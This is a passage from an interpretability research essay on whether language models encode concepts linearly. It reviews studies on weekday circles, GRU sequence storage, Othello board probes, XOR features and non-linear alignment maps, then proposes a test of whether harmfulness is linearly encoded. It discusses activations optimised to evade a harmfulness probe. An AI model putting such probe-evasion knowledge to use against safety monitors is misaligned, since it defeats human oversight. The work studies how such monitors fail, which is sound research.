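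Harding's test for misrepresentation would help separate these possibilities. Researchers could take an evading activation and shift it along the harmfulness direction until its score matches that of an ordinary harmful request. If the model then refused, it had probably misjudged the request. The same shift should not make it refuse harmless requests that already score that high. If it does, the edit may have forced the refusal. If the model still complied with the evading request after the shift, it might have registered the harm already and failed to act on it, or the direction might play no part in refusal for that kind of input.

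## What evidence against linear encoding looks like

Some networks encode concepts non-linearly. Researchers found these encodings by studying ordinary inputs, and in the best cases they identified the encoding's shape and used it to change the network's output predictably. A fooled probe is much weaker evidence against linear encoding, because it doesn't indicate what other shape the encoding might have.

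### Weekdays on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. A feature that seems to need two may be two separate features. A city's location, for example, splits into latitude and longitude, which can each have a direction. Engels and colleagues therefore called a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together.

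They searched for such features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar features from sparse autoencoders. In GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. Mistral had circles for days and months.

A circle in a plot of a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. GPT-2 represents the weekdays in a circle but solved only 8 of 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 and Llama 3 8B solved 29, so Engels and colleagues tested their interventions on those two models. They fitted a linear map from the activation to a circle, moved the point to another day's position, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the model's preferred answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about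 the other day.

They also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle, and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle. Ordinary prompts don't produce most of these points, so hidden pathways might have contributed, but those pathways would be unlikely to produce answers in the right order around the circle by accident. Mistral also placed "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

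The first version of the paper was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, which started a dispute about what "linear" means. Engels and colleagues now agree that the circles are linear in that each lies in a small linear subspace, and non-linear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension. The circles also seem to fit Olah's definition, which requires features to add and scale. In GPT-2, the circle's radius grows with the feature's intensity, so the structure resembles a cone. The circles therefore refute the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but not the claim that features behave linearly.

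Linear probes can easily read these circles. Suppose the seven days lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. A probe that points towards Monday gives Monday a score of 1, its two neighbours 0.62 and the other days less, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from all the other days. The evidence against one-dimensional encoding came from the arrangement of the days and the effects of moving them, and did not depend on any probe failing.

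The result also depends on which concept the researcher probes for. No straight line in this plane separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days. If morning lectures fell on those three days, a researcher who probed the plane for "days with a morning lecture" would conclude that the concept was non-linear.

### Position stored as size

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) reported a better counterexample in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. A GRU reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single running activation. Networks with 48 to 1,024 dimensions each repeated at least 95% of sequences without error.

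Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each sequence position had its own linear subspace. They then tried a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. Third, they guessed that a token's vector has the same direction wherever the token occurs, with a length set by its position. They tested each guess by editing the activation to change chosen tokens and checking whether the network produced the altered sequence.

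| Assumed encoding | 48 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Position as size | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

A small invented example shows how storage by size works. Suppose there are only two tokens, with values +1 and −1, and the network stores three of them in a single number:

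h = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃

The sign of h gives the first token, because the other two terms add up to at most 3. Subtracting 4x₁ leaves a number whose sign gives the second token, and so on. But no linear probe can read the second token directly from h. As h rises from −7 to 7 in steps of 2, the second token's signs are −, −, +, +, −, −, +, +, and a single threshold gets at most six of the eight right. The GRU can do the subtraction because each token it produces becomes its next input.

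The size-based edits also worked on the large networks, which had linear subspaces, so a successful edit doesn't prove that a network uses the encoding the edit assumes. The case against linear encoding in the small networks depends on the contrast between the methods. At 64 dimensions, the size-based edits succeeded 87% of the time and the linear ones at most 1%. Csordás and colleagues also checked that the linear method could work on networks this small, and it succeeded on networks of the same size that they had trained without feeding the outputs back in.

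This encoding is still roughly a weighted sum of fixed vectors, so it satisfies the condition that Garg and colleagues call linear representation. But it violates Olah's condition on scaling, because lengthening the vector for a token in third place makes it represent the same token in second place, rather than making the token more strongly present.

Ordinary non-linear probes failed as badly as linear ones on the 64-dimensional networks, but a probe designed to remove one token at a time was about 98% accurate. So if linear and ordinary non-linear probes both fail on obfuscated activations, the information may still be there in a form that neither can decode.

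The result refutes the strong form of the LRH, but it may not apply to harmfulness in a language model. The encoding appeared only in the smaller GRUs, and Csordás and colleagues did not look for it in transformers. It also suits a list that the network outputs in order. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples from language models, including spirals that encode numbers in two-digit addition. They also cite evidence that a linear map can capture how a model gets from a country to its capital but not from a company to its chief executive, apparently because companies and their chief executives appear together less often in training text.

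### Black and white, or mine and yours

The best-known false alarm about non-linear encoding involves the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves without telling it the rules or that there was a board. They then probed its activations for the state of each square (black, white or empty). The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with about 27–29% for the same model with random weights. The error rate of non-linear probes fell as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25–26% for the random-weight model.

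Li and colleagues also edited activations until the non-linear probe decoded a different board, and the model began to predict moves that were legal on the new board. They concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form. This evidence was much stronger than an attack that makes a probe fail, because freshly trained linear probes had failed on ordinary inputs, non-linear ones had succeeded, the random model provided a control, and the edits had changed the model's predictions as expected.

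The conclusion was still wrong, because they had probed for the wrong feature. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the labels described earlier, which mark whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. With these labels, the accuracy of linear probes rose from at most 75% to over 99% in the last three layers. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracy with the same labels.

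To see why the first labelling failed, let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc belongs to the player to move when the product ct is +1. If the model stores ct along a direction, a linear probe for colour gives the right answer on black's turns and the opposite colour on white's. A non-linear probe that can also read t from the activation can multiply the two to get (ct)t = c, so it can recover the colour even if the model never computes it.

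This also explains the 75% figure. About half the squares are empty on average, and the model encodes emptiness linearly. A probe that classified every empty square correctly and guessed the colour of every disc at random would therefore be about 75% accurate.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed their interpretation by editing the model's activations. When they added a direction to flip a disc from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted legal moves contained an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier non-linear edits and 2.72 with no edit.

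Whether an encoding counts as linear depends on the choice of feature. If a model stores the square of the distance between two objects because Newton's law of gravity uses the square, one could call this a non-linear encoding of distance or a linear encoding of squared distance. But if researchers can redefine the feature after every failure, no result can count against the linear representation hypothesis. In Othello, the new definition had independent support, because the rules treat the two players symmetrically and edits to the model's activations worked.

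The same mistake is possible with harmfulness. People might label requests by whether the answer could cause harm, while the model encodes whether the person asking seems to intend harm. A linear probe trained on those labels could fail even though the model encodes apparent intent along one direction.

### Unrelated features and their XOR

Linear probes failed in Othello because of the feature the researchers chose. They can also succeed on features that a model has no obvious reason to track. For example, linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B can read the XOR of two unrelated features, which is true when exactly one of them is true.

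One test used statements about where cities are. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and each statement had a negated version. At layer 14, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether a statement either began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both (the XOR of the two properties). This information has no obvious use. Other arbitrary pairs of properties gave similar results, though for one pair in a different model the accuracy was at most 75%. A probe can reach 75% without any XOR information by getting three of the four combinations right.

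This is surprising because a linear encoding of two features doesn't by itself let a linear probe read their XOR. As in the earlier example of a non-linear encoding of harm, no straight line in the plane of the two features separates the cases where the XOR is true from those where it is false. A linear probe can separate them only if the activation also varies in a third direction.

A slight interaction between the features would be enough. Let a and b be +1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, and suppose that b slightly changes how the model writes a:

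h = a(u + bδ) + bv = au + bv + abδ

Here u and v are the main directions of the two features, and δ is a short vector perpendicular to both. The product ab is −1 exactly when one feature is present without the other, so a probe along δ reads the XOR. The model need not use this term, which may be only a side effect of computing many features with shared components. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the effect, because shuffling the model's weights largely removed it.

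By the definition of representation formation, LLaMA-2-13B linearly represents "begins with Alice or contains 'not', but not both" over these statements. Because this holds even for such an arbitrary combination, a successful probe for harmfulness does not by itself show that the model uses harmfulness as a concept.

XORs also give a probe a new way to fail. Suppose a is harmfulness, b is whether a request is in French, and every training request is in English. Then b is always −1, and the XOR term varies with harmfulness just as the main term does. A probe fitted by subtracting class averages uses both terms. If u has length 1 and δ has length s, its score is proportional to

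a(1 − s²b)

The score is a(1 + s²) for English requests and a(1 − s²) for French ones, where s is the strength of the XOR term relative to the main one. If s is 1, every French request scores zero. If s is 0.1, the scores are 1.01a and 0.99a, so changing the language hardly matters. When the training data is all in one language, this effect can occur even though harmfulness and language are uncorrelated in that data.

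In LLaMA-2-13B, the XOR terms seem to be weak. The presence of "not" and of "Alice:" appeared along the first and third main directions of variation, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's. A theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that a model would need roughly 2^(n/2) dimensions to make every XOR of n features readable, including XORs of three or more features. The 5,120 dimensions of LLaMA-2-13B would be enough for at most 24 features.

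### What a flexible reader can find in any network

More flexible readers might find encodings that linear probes miss, but a reader that is flexible enough will succeed on almost any network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for interventions, which researchers often treat as stronger evidence than probes.

They studied alignment maps, which translate a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. Each map is reversible, so a researcher can translate an activation, change one variable, translate it back and see whether the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. DAS does this with a linear map. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function, and proved that a perfect map then exists between any network and any algorithm, under five assumptions:

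- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption explains most of the result. If every input has its own activation, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from its activation, compute what the algorithm would output, and choose an activation that leads to that output. Because the map does this computation itself, its success is almost no evidence of how the network organises information.

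The problem also appears in practice. Sutter and colleagues studied the task of naming a gift's recipient, which Makelov and colleagues had also used. With a non-linear map, they aligned a simple algorithm for this task perfectly with Pythia models that had random weights, and they also aligned it with trained models too small to do the task. Linear maps worked well only on the trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's performance did. Sutter and colleagues say they are tempted to take this as support for linear encoding but can't formally justify the inference.

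The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but it may not be possible to learn that map from limited data, and the map may not work on new inputs. The learned non-linear map failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences. So a non-linear map or probe is informative only if researchers limit its capacity, test it on new material and show that it fails on a random network. The non-linear probes for Othello did fail on a random network, but even they recovered a feature that the model probably didn't use in that form.

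### A proposed test for harmfulness

These cases suggest how researchers could test whether a model encodes harmfulness linearly. What follows is a proposal, not a report of an experiment.

Researchers would first fix the model, the layer, the token position and the definition of harm. They would also label every request under a few related definitions, such as whether the user seems to intend harm and whether the topic is dangerous. Choosing these definitions in advance would let them check for an Othello-style mistake without redefining harm after every failure.

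Each harmful request would have a harmless partner with nearly the same wording, length and format, and a text-only classifier should do little better than guessing at telling them apart. Language, tone and subject should vary within both classes, because an attribute that never changes can distort a probe through an XOR term.

The test would use two sets of activations. The natural set would come from unoptimised requests, including unusual ones. The evading set would come from optimised inputs containing harmful requests that an earlier probe missed. It would also need harmless requests optimised in the same way, because otherwise a classifier could succeed by telling optimised inputs from unoptimised ones, without detecting harm.

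Researchers would then train linear readers and small non-linear ones on the natural set, on the evading set and on both together. Accuracy on the training data is uninformative, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a linear reader can almost always separate 2,000 activations perfectly, even if the labels are random. The test data should therefore contain new topics and activations from separate optimisation runs. With 2,000 test activations, an error rate of 5% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so a gap of three points between readers would be clear.

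Two controls would help to interpret such a gap. One is to train the same readers on a copy of the model with random weights, to see how much the readers can learn without the model's training. The other is to repeat the comparison on a planted linear concept, as suggested earlier, to see how large a gap can arise without non-linear encoding.

Finally, the researchers would edit the model's activations. To test for a linear encoding, they would swap only the component along the harmfulness direction between a request and its partner, which keeps that component within its natural range. They would discard edits that push later units outside their ordinary ranges, and compare the rest with equally large shifts in random directions. The edits should change both the model's answer to a question about harm and its tendency to refuse. To test for a non-linear encoding, they would have to propose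 a shape and use it to predict which edits work, as Csordás and colleagues did.

The table gives proposed verdicts. A reader "works" if its error rate on new material is within a tolerance set in advance.

| Outcome | Proposed verdict |
|---|---|
| One linear reader works on both sets | Harmfulness is linearly readable across both, and the earlier probe was badly fitted |
| Separate linear readers work on each set, but no single one works on both | Counts against one fixed direction, but not against linear encoding within each set |
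| Linear readers work on the natural set, but only non-linear ones work on the evading set, and the controls rule out other explanations | Counts against linear encoding over evading inputs, but not over ordinary requests |
| Only non-linear readers work on the natural set, the controls rule out other explanations, and edits based on a proposed shape succeed | Strong evidence against linear encoding of harmfulness at that layer |
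| Only non-linear readers work for the main definition of harm, but a linear one works for a related definition | The model may linearly encode the related concept |
| Non-linear readers work equally well on the model with random weights | No verdict, because the readers may have learned the task themselves |
| No reader works on the evading set | No verdict on the shape of the encoding |
| A linear reader works, but edits along its direction have no effect | The representation exists, but the test has not shown that the model uses it |

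A fooled probe is compatible with every row and is about as likely under a linear encoding as under a non-linear one. The fourth outcome, however, would be very unlikely if the encoding were linear.

When no reader works on the evading set, the model may have misjudged the requests, or it may have encoded their harmfulness in a form that the chosen readers can't detect, as the small GRUs did with their tokens. Asking the model whether each request is harmful would help distinguish these two cases, although the question itself changes the activations.
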